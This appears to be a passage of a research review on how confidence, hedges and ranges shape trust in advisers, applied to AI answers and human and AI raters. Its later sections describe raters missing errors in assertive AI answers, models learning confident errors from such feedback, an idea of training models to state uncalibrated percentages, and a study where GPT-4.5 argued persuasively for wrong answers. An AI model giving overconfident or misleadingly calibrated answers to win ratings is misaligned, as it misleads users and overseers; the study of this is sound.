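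The correlation among students with weak evidence suggests that a quick answer can persuade even when little evidence supports it. Personality may explain part of this, since dominant people and those less open to new experience were also more persuasive when their evidence was weak.

A written answer graded on its own has no equivalent of speaking first. The closest thing may be stating the answer plainly at the start. The experiment shows that a better-informed person can persuade a partner through text alone, but not how much "I am certain" or "I think" would have changed the outcome.

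### Doubt as a sign of expertise

*Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (Karmarkar and Tormala, 2010) reported that experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala proposed that people expect experts to be sure of themselves, so an expert who admits some doubt surprises them, and they become more involved and think harder about the message. If the arguments are good, the extra thought makes them more likely to agree. By the same reasoning, expressing doubt should make an expert less persuasive when the arguments are weak, because readers will notice the weaknesses.

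In 2024 Løhre and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with 1,018 people and found no sign of the predicted pattern. Certainty made experts slightly more persuasive, by 0.28 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). For non-experts the estimate was 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These results give little reason to expect a hedge to make an AI answer more persuasive just because readers regard the system as an expert.

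Doubt may signal expertise to some listeners. Palmeira and Heath found that reflective thinkers, identified by high scores on a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, favored moderate confidence. They tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, while people with low scores took it as a sign of expertise. This pattern appeared both when participants evaluated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, but it disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was easy to be certain about.

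Price and Stone's third experiment had suggested the opposite, since students who enjoyed thinking seemed more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two results may not conflict, because people who enjoy thinking aren't necessarily good at trick puzzles. Pulford and colleagues measured enjoyment of thinking in two experiments and found no link with persuasiveness in either.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies between predictions, even if this lowers their average confidence. This inference is sensible because a forecaster whose confidence varies may be able to tell easy questions from hard ones, but a judge who sees only one answer can't know whether the confidence varies.

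### Probabilities and ranges

The strongest evidence against a simple confidence heuristic comes from Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which distinguishes between an adviser who is unsure and advice that is uncertain. An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" is expressing doubt about their own judgment. An adviser can say "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" with complete confidence, because the uncertainty is about the game.

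In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many predicted the results of basketball or baseball games. In the first six, participants learned that each piece of advice came from a different person, so they couldn't work out who was reliable. All the advice was good, because the experimenters took it from betting markets. Participants rated the advice and earned more if they predicted the games correctly.

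Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording, and a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results in detail. The table combines information from both.

| What the adviser said | Rating compared with a flat prediction ("The Cubs will win") |
|---|---|
| "I am very confident that …" | Better |
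| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Better |
| "I am 57% confident that …" | About the same |
| A range of total points | No worse |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am not sure, but …" | Worse |

The top and bottom rows show that people reward strengtheners and penalize hedges. The middle rows are hard to reconcile with a general dislike of uncertainty. Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when they made their own predictions.

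When Gaertig and Simmons had participants choose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate probability, 82% to 84% chose the second. That is a larger majority than the two thirds who preferred Price and Stone's overconfident adviser, and it appears to show the opposite preference.

The two results are compatible because both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities. People may prefer a probability to a flat prediction, but also prefer a high probability to a middling one. A laboratory study in the 2018 paper supports this, since people's preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher. A flat prediction about a baseball game may also not be credible, a possibility raised in the blog post.

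#### Do people follow advice that comes with a range?

People may admire an adviser and still ignore the advice, so in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured how people used the advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Ten studies were about sports, one was about COVID-19 deaths in the United States, and one was about the preferences of people who had answered an earlier survey.

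Participants first made their own forecast, such as the total number of points in a football game. They then saw the best guess of a statistical model or, in two studies, of a human adviser. Some participants also saw a range around the guess, such as 45 points with a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the one they had been shown, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus.

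In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those. The exception was a baseball study, in which 49.6% of choices favored the advice when it came with a range and 50.6% when it didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The gains were small, typically about 3 percentage points. In the largest study, with 3,842 football fans, a range raised the share of choices that favored the model from 30.4% to 33.1%. Two studies measured the weight of advice instead. The increase from 0.30 to 0.32 for football was not significant, but the increase from 0.48 to 0.52 for COVID-19 deaths was.

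A range can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one study, the human adviser's forecasts were random numbers, and participants' own forecasts were more accurate. Adding a range to those forecasts still raised the share of choices that favored the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another study, a range had about the same effect on good advice as on random advice.

These studies also didn't compare a range with a claim of certainty. Participants who saw no range read that 45 points was the model's "best prediction," which already implies that the result could differ. The studies show that adding a range to a best guess rarely does harm and usually helps a little.

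Studies of public trust in statistics are broadly consistent with this. Across five studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) found little evidence that numerical statements of uncertainty reduce trust. Uncertainty did slightly reduce trust overall, but the reduction occurred with explicit verbal statements. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number. This doesn't necessarily contradict the study by Gaertig and Simmons, because people can use a forecast more and still trust scientists in general less. The same review cites a finding that mild words such as "may" and "possibly" had no effect on credibility.

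### Why a range can help when "I'm not sure" hurts

A range contains information that "I'm not sure" doesn't. Suppose you expect a football game to end with 70 total points, and an adviser's best guess is 45. If the adviser adds that there is a 75% chance the total will be between 30 and 60, you have a reason to think your own guess is too high, whereas adding "I'm not sure" gives you a reason to ignore the adviser.

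Participants in the 2023 studies seem to have used ranges in this way. In 11 of the studies, Gaertig and Simmons could compare people whose own forecasts fell inside the range with people whose forecasts fell outside it. Seeing the range significantly increased advice-following in eight of these studies for the outside group, but in only two for the inside group. In the COVID-19 study, people in the inside group gave the advice less weight when they saw the range (0.37 rather than 0.43), perhaps because it reassured them that their own forecast was reasonable.

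We can also work out how much weight a sensible listener should give the advice. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

w = s² / (s² + a²)

Here s and a are the typical errors of the listener's own estimate and the adviser's, measured as standard deviations. Suppose s is 20 points. A listener who assumes the adviser's typical error is the same gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If the adviser then states a 75% range of 15 points either side, this implies a typical error of about 13 points and raises the weight to 0.70. But a listener who had assumed a typical error of only 10 points would lower the weight from 0.80 to 0.70. Stating a range therefore raises the weight given to advisers whom listeners would otherwise underrate.

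When an adviser says "I'm not sure," the listener normally expects the adviser's error to be larger. If the listener now assumes a typical error of 30 points, the weight on the advice falls to 0.31. This applies the Bayesian account to numerical estimates, and under that account the results of both groups of experiments can be correct.

#### Does a range also make the adviser seem competent?

In the survey study, participants chose the adviser's guess 40.6% of the time when they saw a 75% range, 40.8% when they saw a 95% range and 34.8% when they saw no range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may mainly value the sign that an adviser is taking uncertainty into account, and care less about how much uncertainty there is.

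The equal effect of the two ranges is weak evidence for that, because a listener who understood them perfectly would treat them alike. For example, a best guess of 56 people out of 100 came with either a 75% range of 50 to 62 or a 95% range of 46 to 66. Both imply a standard deviation of about 5, so they express the same amount of uncertainty.

Better support comes from the participants' ratings of accuracy. They rated the adviser's guess at 5.4 out of 9 without a range, 5.7 with the 75% range and 5.8 with the 95% range, though the guesses were the same. Their ratings of their own accuracy didn't change. When Gaertig and Simmons took the ratings of the adviser into account, the effect of a range on people's choices fell from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it relies on correlations, but it suggests that a range does make an adviser seem more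 competent. An adviser normally needs data or a method to produce a range, whereas anyone can say "I'm not sure." (The adviser with random forecasts benefited from the same impression.)

It may also matter whether a phrase refers to the speaker or to the world. "I am uncertain" suggests that someone else might know better, while "it is uncertain" suggests that nobody does. The title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) indicates a similar difference for expressions of certainty. But this distinction can't explain all of the 2018 results, because advisers were penalized for "will probably win", which refers to the game, but not for "I am 57% confident", which refers to the speaker. A precise number seems to prevent the penalty even when it describes the adviser's own confidence.

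These findings may not apply to all types of questions. In a talk, Rude (2023) predicted that experts would seem more credible with a single figure when the answer is knowable, and with a range when the outcome depends on chance. Most of the evidence in favor of ranges comes from sports, where everyone accepts that chance plays a part. However, ranges also had one of their larger effects in the survey study, where the true numbers were fixed because people had already given their answers. Participants could not look those numbers up, which may have made a range seem reasonable.

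### What the hedges in AI answers resemble

Most hedges in AI answers resemble "I'm not sure" rather than a range. In "I think it is 53", the hedge refers only to the speaker and doesn't indicate which other numbers are possible or how likely they are. A model could attach it to any answer. Given the experiments with people, we should expect readers who can't check such an answer to trust it less than a plain statement. They may react the same way to "It is probably 53."

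Some AI answers express uncertainty as a probability or a range, such as a 60% chance of rain or a cost of between $300 and $500. The evidence from humans gives no reason to expect a penalty for these answers, which may even be more persuasive than those that give a single figure. An experiment that counted every expression of uncertainty as a hedge could therefore combine a negative effect with a positive one and find almost no overall effect.

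A developer could also try to avoid the penalty by training a model to write "I am 60% confident that" instead of "I'm not sure, but". People rated advice with a percentage about as highly as a flat prediction. The percentage would help them only if it were roughly accurate. The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests that it often wouldn't be, and readers who can't check the answer couldn't check the percentage.

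## Experiments in which the speaker's errors come to light

If listeners find out that a claim was wrong, they usually think worse of a speaker who was certain of it than of one who hedged, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But this penalty disappears fairly easily, and it shows up more reliably in what people say about an adviser than in whether they follow the advice.

### Witnesses caught in a mistake

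In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested the hypothesis with invented court cases. In one experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial about a campus break-in. The key witness either said "I'm certain of it" or admitted that he wasn't (Lebensfeld, 2022, *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses Are Poorly Calibrated*). In half of the versions he also made a mistake, claiming that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*).

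Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both did. They were as likely to give a guilty verdict after hearing the unsure witness who erred as after hearing the certain witness who didn't, although with only about 12 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

Another 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. One was sure of everything. The other was sure about the accident and that day's weather, but less sure about what they had been doing earlier in the day. At first, people found the witness who was sure of everything more credible. They then learned that both witnesses were right about the weather and wrong about their own earlier movements, and the fully confident witness lost the lead. (Jarrett reports that the less confident witness moved ahead,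 while Lebensfeld describes the two as about equally credible.)

To test whether people simply favor witnesses who admit some doubt, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, added a witness who expressed doubt about a detail that was right and certainty about one that was wrong. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom people believed. Witnesses ended up credible if they had expressed doubt about the details they got wrong.

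In another experiment by the same team, a confident witness lost credibility after naming the wrong person as a passenger in one of the cars. When participants then learned that this person had an identical twin, who had probably been the real passenger, the witness's credibility returned to its original level. The testimony was still false, but the witness now had a good reason for being certain, so people seem to penalize unjustified certainty rather than error itself.

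A confident error can also reduce trust in a witness's later claims. Lebensfeld cites a 2020 study in which a witness picked someone known to be innocent from a lineup and later made another identification. People trusted the later identification less if the witness had been highly confident in the earlier mistake.

### Why a confident error costs more than a hedged one

Bayes' rule can explain the penalty without assuming that listeners dislike arrogance. Suppose there are two kinds of speaker, both right 60% of the time. Calibrated speakers, 80% of the total, usually hedge when they are wrong. Bluffers, the other 20%, sound confident 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong.

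| Out of 100 statements | Calibrated speaker | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 45 | 54 |
| Hedged and right | 15 | 6 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 36 |
| Hedged and wrong | 35 | 4 |

A listener who catches a stranger in one confident error can work out the chance that this stranger is calibrated:

P(calibrated | confident error) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.36) ≈ 0.36

After one confident error, the chance that the stranger isn't a bluffer falls from 80% to about 36%. A second confident error would lower it to about 7%. But if the stranger had hedged the first error, the chance would have risen to about 97%, because bluffers hardly ever hedge. The listener learns much less from correct answers. One confident correct answer lowers the chance only from 80% to 77%.

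The listener mainly wants to know whether to believe the stranger's next confident statement. That statement has an 81% chance of being right before any errors, 67% after a confident error, and 89% after a hedged error. This is why a witness who hedged an error can be more credible than one who stated it confidently.

For simplicity, the example assumes that both kinds of speaker are equally knowledgeable. In practice an error also suggests that the speaker knows less, so even a hedged error will usually lower the speaker's credibility.

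Even after a bluffer is exposed, a sensible listener will also still believe the bluffer's statements, which deserve 60% credence, more than a calibrated speaker's hedged statements, which deserve only 30%.

Adults seem to judge informants by both how often they are right and how well they know the limits of their own knowledge. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (2026), Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues had informants say which of two blocks would make a machine play music. Some informants claimed to be certain and others admitted they were guessing, and the machine then contradicted them. When the researchers compared people's later choices with several Bayesian models, the model that best matched adults used both accuracy and self-knowledge. Four-year-olds' choices fitted a model that used only accuracy, and three-year-olds showed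 limited evidence of tracking even accuracy.

### Children and distracted adults

To penalize a speaker for misplaced confidence, a listener has to remember what the speaker claimed, how sure they sounded and whether they were right, and then combine all three. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney and other colleagues studied how hard this is by comparing adults with children aged 5 and 6.

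*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) describes a task in which participants heard about an accident from two witnesses, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One witness sounded confident both times, and the other sounded confident only when right. Both then made further claims with confidence, and participants chose whom to believe. Adults chose the witness who had sounded unsure when wrong. Children, and adults who had to do a second task at the same time, chose the witness who had always sounded confident.

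The children noticed the errors, since they could use accuracy and confidence separately, but they failed to combine the two. Adults can combine them, but apparently only when they are paying attention, while following a confident tone takes little effort. People who rate AI answers quickly, with several other criteria in mind, may therefore behave more like the distracted adults than the attentive ones.

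Children find the choice easier when one speaker is always wrong and the other is always right. Brosseau-Liard and her co-authors showed some four- and five-year-olds videos of a confident woman who made false claims, such as that whales live in the ground, and a hesitant woman who made true ones. The women then disagreed about unfamiliar animals. Children who had seen the earlier claims sided with the confident woman on about 41% of trials, compared with 59% for children who hadn't. Among those who had seen them, the older half sided with her on 32% of trials and the younger half on 49%.

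Researchers disagree about when children begin to use a speaker's calibration. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, a study of 662 children aged 3 to 12, found evidence that children learn from how well calibrated a speaker has been.

### When feedback is free, missing or costly

In the mock trials, participants could easily apply the penalty because the experimenters told them exactly which details were wrong. They also had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong witness. Sah and colleagues used a task with prizes, and measured both what people thought of an adviser and how much they followed the advice.

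In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures then named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence level. Participants could then revise their estimates. More accurate estimates improved their chances of winning $100.

For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong by 20 to 40 pounds every time. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without stating a confidence level, and participants got no feedback. This let the researchers see how much influence the adviser had kept.

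Participants then rated the adviser on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor". The average ratings, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

| Adviser | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the credibility ratings of accurate advisers by 0.33 points and lowered those of inaccurate advisers by 0.61. Both differences were statistically significant, and they support the calibration hypothesis.

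The weight of advice averaged 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. Confidence made no significant difference (0.67 for confident advisers and 0.71 for hesitant ones), and its effect didn't depend significantly on whether the adviser had been accurate. People rated the confidently wrong adviser worst, but there was no clear sign that they followed this adviser less than the hesitantly wrong one. Sah and colleagues suggest that the weight of advice may be a less reliable measure than the ratings, or that it also reflects influences people aren't aware of.

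#### Removing the feedback or charging for it

The second study had 377 participants and only five photographs, all with confidence levels. One group learned for free after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and a second group never found out. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, half of what a perfect estimate earned.

| Feedback | Credibility: confident / hesitant adviser | Weight of advice: confident / hesitant adviser |
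|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 / 3.62 (not significant) | 0.72 / 0.63 (not significant) |
| None | 3.54 / 3.20 | 0.93 / 0.60 |
| For sale | No significant difference | 0.77 / 0.54 |

The averages in the top row combine accurate and inaccurate advisers, so they hide the penalty for being confident and wrong. When feedback was free, inaccurate advisers again got lower credibility ratings if they had been confident (2.39) than if they had been hesitant (2.98). Accurate advisers got about the same rating either way. The weight of advice again depended on accuracy rather than confidence.

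Without feedback, people rated confident advisers as more credible and followed them much more closely, and accuracy made no difference to either measure. They rated the confident, accurate adviser's credibility more cautiously than people who could verify the advice did (3.54 versus 4.41), but they gave the advice about the same weight (0.89 versus 0.84).

When participants could buy feedback, accuracy significantly affected only credibility, and confidence significantly affected only the weight of advice. Among people who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones. Among those who bought it at least once, the weights were 0.67 and 0.68. Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how careful they were.

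People also bought feedback on confident advisers less often, an average of 0.63 times out of five opportunities, compared with 1.58 times for hesitant advisers. Whether the adviser was right did not affect how often they bought it.

Sah and colleagues' participants tended to check hedged statements before confident ones. This is understandable if people assume that a confident adviser must be right, but it makes bluffers harder to catch. In the example with two kinds of speaker, the chance that the speaker is calibrated becomes 36% if a confident statement turns out to be wrong and 77% if it turns out to be right. For a hedged statement, the figures are 97% and 91%. A listener who wants to know whether a speaker is bluffing should therefore check the confident statements first.

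#### How obvious the miscalibration has to be

Price and Stone's students also received feedback on the stocks, but still preferred the overconfident adviser to one who was right just as often. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations: the students didn't have to make their own forecasts, they apparently had no money at stake, and the two advisers' confidence differed by only 15 percentage points.

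A difference that small is hard to detect. Over 24 forecasts, luck alone typically shifts an adviser's success rate by about 9 points in either direction, so even a careful student couldn't be sure that someone who claimed 80% was overconfident. By contrast, if an adviser's claims of 95% confidence were honest, five errors in a row would happen about three times in ten million. Listeners may therefore fail to penalize mild overconfidence even when they see every outcome.

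Underconfidence seems to go unpunished even when it is obvious. An adviser whose 30% confidence was accurate would be right five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Yet accurate advisers lost only 0.33 credibility points for hesitating in the first study, and no significant amount in the second. People mostly penalize confident errors, so these results don't fit well with the simplest form of the calibration hypothesis, in which people reward good calibration and punish any miscalibration.

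### How confident speakers escape the penalty

In three earlier studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), people who had acted confident didn't lose status after others saw clear evidence of how badly they had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that people in those studies had mostly shown confidence through posture and tone of voice, while the mock witnesses had expressed it in words.

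To test whether it matters how people express confidence, experimenters asked participants to choose a partner for a task such as guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some participants read a statement from each candidate. The confident candidate claimed to have done better on a practice test than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one expected to be below average. Other participants instead watched or met the candidates, who talked about things like where they were from. The confident candidate had an open posture and a firm voice, and the cautious one looked down and spoke quietly. Participants then learned that both candidates had done equally badly or, if they had met the candidates in person, that both were average.

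The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate before and after they learned the scores.

| Experiment | Confidence in words | Confidence in manner |
|---|---|---|
| Men on video (444 participants) | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Repeat with an age-guessing task (201) | 59% → 36% | 69% → 66% |
| Women on video (311) | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
| Men in person (256) | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |

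The verbal claim helped at first and then backfired, while the confident manner remained an advantage. Tenney and her co-authors attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A test score can contradict a person's claim to have done better than most people, but a person who leans back and speaks firmly hasn't claimed anything in particular.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, both candidates denied ever having been confident about the task. Participants rated the believability of the confident candidate's denial at 3.63 out of 6 when the candidate had expressed confidence through manner, and 2.33 when the candidate had expressed it in words. In the other, all participants watched the same videos, in which one man nodded firmly as he tapped answers on a tablet and another hesitated. Some participants thought the men were taking the practice test, and others thought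 they were rating products. The confident manner hurt the first man only when participants thought he was taking the test. This suggests that people do penalize confident body language when they can connect it to a specific claim that turned out to be wrong.

A written AI answer can't show confidence through posture, but it can imply it through features such as fluent prose, exact figures and neat organization. If plausible deniability works the same way in text, "I am certain that it is 51" should draw a larger penalty when 51 is wrong than a polished explanation that simply arrives at 51, though Tenney and colleagues didn't test this.

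#### Confidence as a commitment

Vullioud and colleagues (2017) explain the penalty as a consequence of commitment. According to the summary of their argument in *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023), a speaker who expresses confidence invites others to rely on the claim and stakes their reputation on it. The risk of a penalty discourages exaggeration, as in the earlier calculation of when to sound confident.

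This account predicts that the penalty for an error depends on why the listener believed the speaker. According to Pozzi and Mazzarella, Vullioud and colleagues found that speakers were penalized more when listeners had trusted them because of their confidence than for another reason, such as a good record. An error that would badly damage a confident stranger's credibility may therefore do little harm to an adviser with a strong reputation.

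Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong can also regain trust if strong evidence had supported their claim, as in the case of the identical twin. Pozzi and Mazzarella confirmed this, and also found that confident speakers who were right lost trust if their evidence was weak. In one of their illustrations, a witness correctly identifies a passenger, but security footage shows that the passenger's back was turned the whole time.

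People may lose trust in a confident speaker even before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Lebensfeld and Smalarz found that learning a witness had seen the crime in poor conditions, such as bad light, reduced belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, leaving both believed at similar rates. Lebensfeld later tested whether this happened because people saw the confident witnesses as poorly calibrated. The results didn't support that explanation, though the experiment may have failed to change how calibrated the witnesses seemed.

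### AI advisers that keep getting it wrong

The speakers in all these experiments were people, or participants thought they were. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond to an AI adviser's record. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. During the first four conversations, a "helpful" version always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" version always argued for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the adviser changed the student's mind on the fifth question.

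In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the helpful version of the adviser persuaded 95% of them, and the unhelpful version persuaded 61%. A third version, which had been right half the time, persuaded 80%. In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers, and all three versions persuaded 88% to 90%.

These students had been very unsure about the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. The third experiment was a harder test, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly decided who saw the correct answers to earlier questions, and replaced some of the conversations with a one-line hint that stated an answer without giving reasons.

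| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Unhelpful | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students were much less likely to follow an adviser that had misled them four times. But a good record can be dangerous too, since 67% of the students whose adviser had one gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded more students than the helpful one, but the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

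Students generally trusted the adviser from the start and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. In the first experiment, when the unhelpful version disagreed with students who got feedback, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, there was no systematic change over the first four conversations.

Students without feedback partly noticed the unhelpful adviser's errors. In the second experiment, they rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect at 4.0 out of 7 for the unhelpful version and 3.0 for the helpful one, but they followed both equally on the final question. As in the study by Sah and colleagues, people were more cautious when judging an adviser than when deciding whether to follow the advice.

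Students could also spot some false claims when they already knew something about the subject. The early conversations were about questions on which students felt very sure of their answers. Across the first two experiments, when the adviser disagreed with students in the first conversation, it persuaded 84% of them when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage of arguing for the truth disappeared on the final questions, where students were unsure.

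The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, again with feedback. Students followed the AI advisers more often (83%, against 65% for the humans), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than it helped the humans.

Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's accuracy but not how confident it sounded. They instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible whether it was right or wrong. The study is strong evidence that people need feedback in order to penalize an adviser's errors, but it can't show whether the unhelpful adviser would have kept more trust by hedging.

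### What a penalty requires

Listeners penalize misplaced confidence when they can see the error, trace it to a speaker who was confident about that claim, check it with little effort, and remember it when the speaker next sounds confident. Few advisers outside a laboratory face feedback like that used by Jones and colleagues, which showed listeners each error and who had made it, took no effort to check, and was only minutes old when the speaker next sounded confident.

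An AI judge that sees each answer once has no memory of the speaker's earlier answers, so it can't use past records to tell a calibrated speaker from a bluffer. Even with a list of past errors, it usually couldn't attribute them to a speaker, because the answers don't carry names.

With a reference solution, the judge can easily check for errors, but it can then reject a wrong answer without relying on the speaker's reputation. If it has no reference solution and can't answer the question itself, it can't see the speaker's errors, much like the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who got no feedback and relied on confidence instead.

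Long answers are a partial exception, because they contain many claims by the same speaker. Participants found the car-accident witnesses less credible on everything after a confident error about one minor detail, and a judge can respond to an answer in the same way. If it recognizes that the second paragraph states a false date with complete certainty, it has reason to give less weight to the certainty of the fourth, even if it can't check anything there. With the numbers from the two-speaker example, its credence in the next confident claim should fall from 81% to 67%.

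## Human ratings of AI answers

People who rate AI answers can often look up the facts, but doing so takes time. Similarly, some participants in Sah and colleagues' study had to pay for feedback, and they bought less of it when the adviser sounded confident. If raters also check confident answers less often, they will reward confident errors, and models trained on their choices will learn to produce more of them.

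### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early experiment on this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions varied how complex the language was.

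The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The three researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
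|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. They also missed more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented information from the request.

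The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence for checking two answers against a list of error types. The researchers combined the crowdworkers' marks by taking the most common verdict, so an error that only one person noticed usually didn't count. This lowers the crowdworkers' rates for every tone, but it doesn't explain why those rates fell as the true rate apparently rose.

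The researchers' percentages imply about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. Samples this small can't establish that assertive answers really contained more errors. They are large enough to show that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers, provided the researchers judged fairly. (They knew what they were testing, and they describe their own marks as not strictly unbiased.)

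The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When told to sound cautious about making sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%.

These changes make the quality scores hard to interpret. Cautious answers scored lowest and assertive ones slightly above the baseline, and the correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. But raters may have marked down the gin answer because they wanted a recipe for sloe gin. Raters also scored assertiveness on a scale labeled "Persuasiveness", which covered how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, so a good answer would probably score higher on it whatever its tone.

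A general impression of quality may also affect how people mark errors. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Crowdworkers may have marked more errors in cautious answers partly because those answers seemed worse overall.

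### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the bias in preference data by counting hedges and strengtheners in four public datasets. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used these datasets to train a reward model. The last column of the table follows from the first two because every pair has one chosen and one rejected text.

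| Marker | Found in chosen texts | Found in rejected texts | How often raters chose a text with this marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Raters therefore disfavored hedges, but they didn't favor strengtheners, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Judging by these counts alone, hedges did barely worse than strengtheners.

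The pairwise comparisons separate the effects of hedges and strengtheners a little better. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with strengtheners. Plain texts beat hedged texts in about 54.5% of pairs if these figures are percentage points, or about 52% if they are ratios.

The three gaps aren't very consistent with each other. If plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9 points and strengthened ones beat hedged ones by 8, plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17. Pairs with a hedge on one side and a strengthener on the other must be fairly rare, so the 8-point gap may be imprecise. One of the datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that not all of the choices came from people.

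#### Why these gaps don't show that hedging caused the rejection

Raters may prefer confident answers to hedged ones because hedged answers are less often correct. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time. At these accuracy rates, a rater who ignored tone, always recognized a correct answer, and flipped a coin when both answers were right or both were wrong would still choose the strengthened answer in 60.5% of pairs.

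That gap of 21 points is much larger than the 8% in the preference data. A rater who recognized the correct answer only half the time, and otherwise flipped a coin, would produce a gap of about 10 points. Most texts in the four datasets aren't answers to multiple-choice questions, so these accuracy rates may not apply to them. But the example shows that raters with no bias could produce gaps of the size that Zhou and colleagues found.

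Hedges also tend to appear in answers that avoid the question. A rater who rejects "I'm not sure, you should ask a doctor" may be objecting to the lack of advice rather than to the doubt.

### From preference data to model behavior

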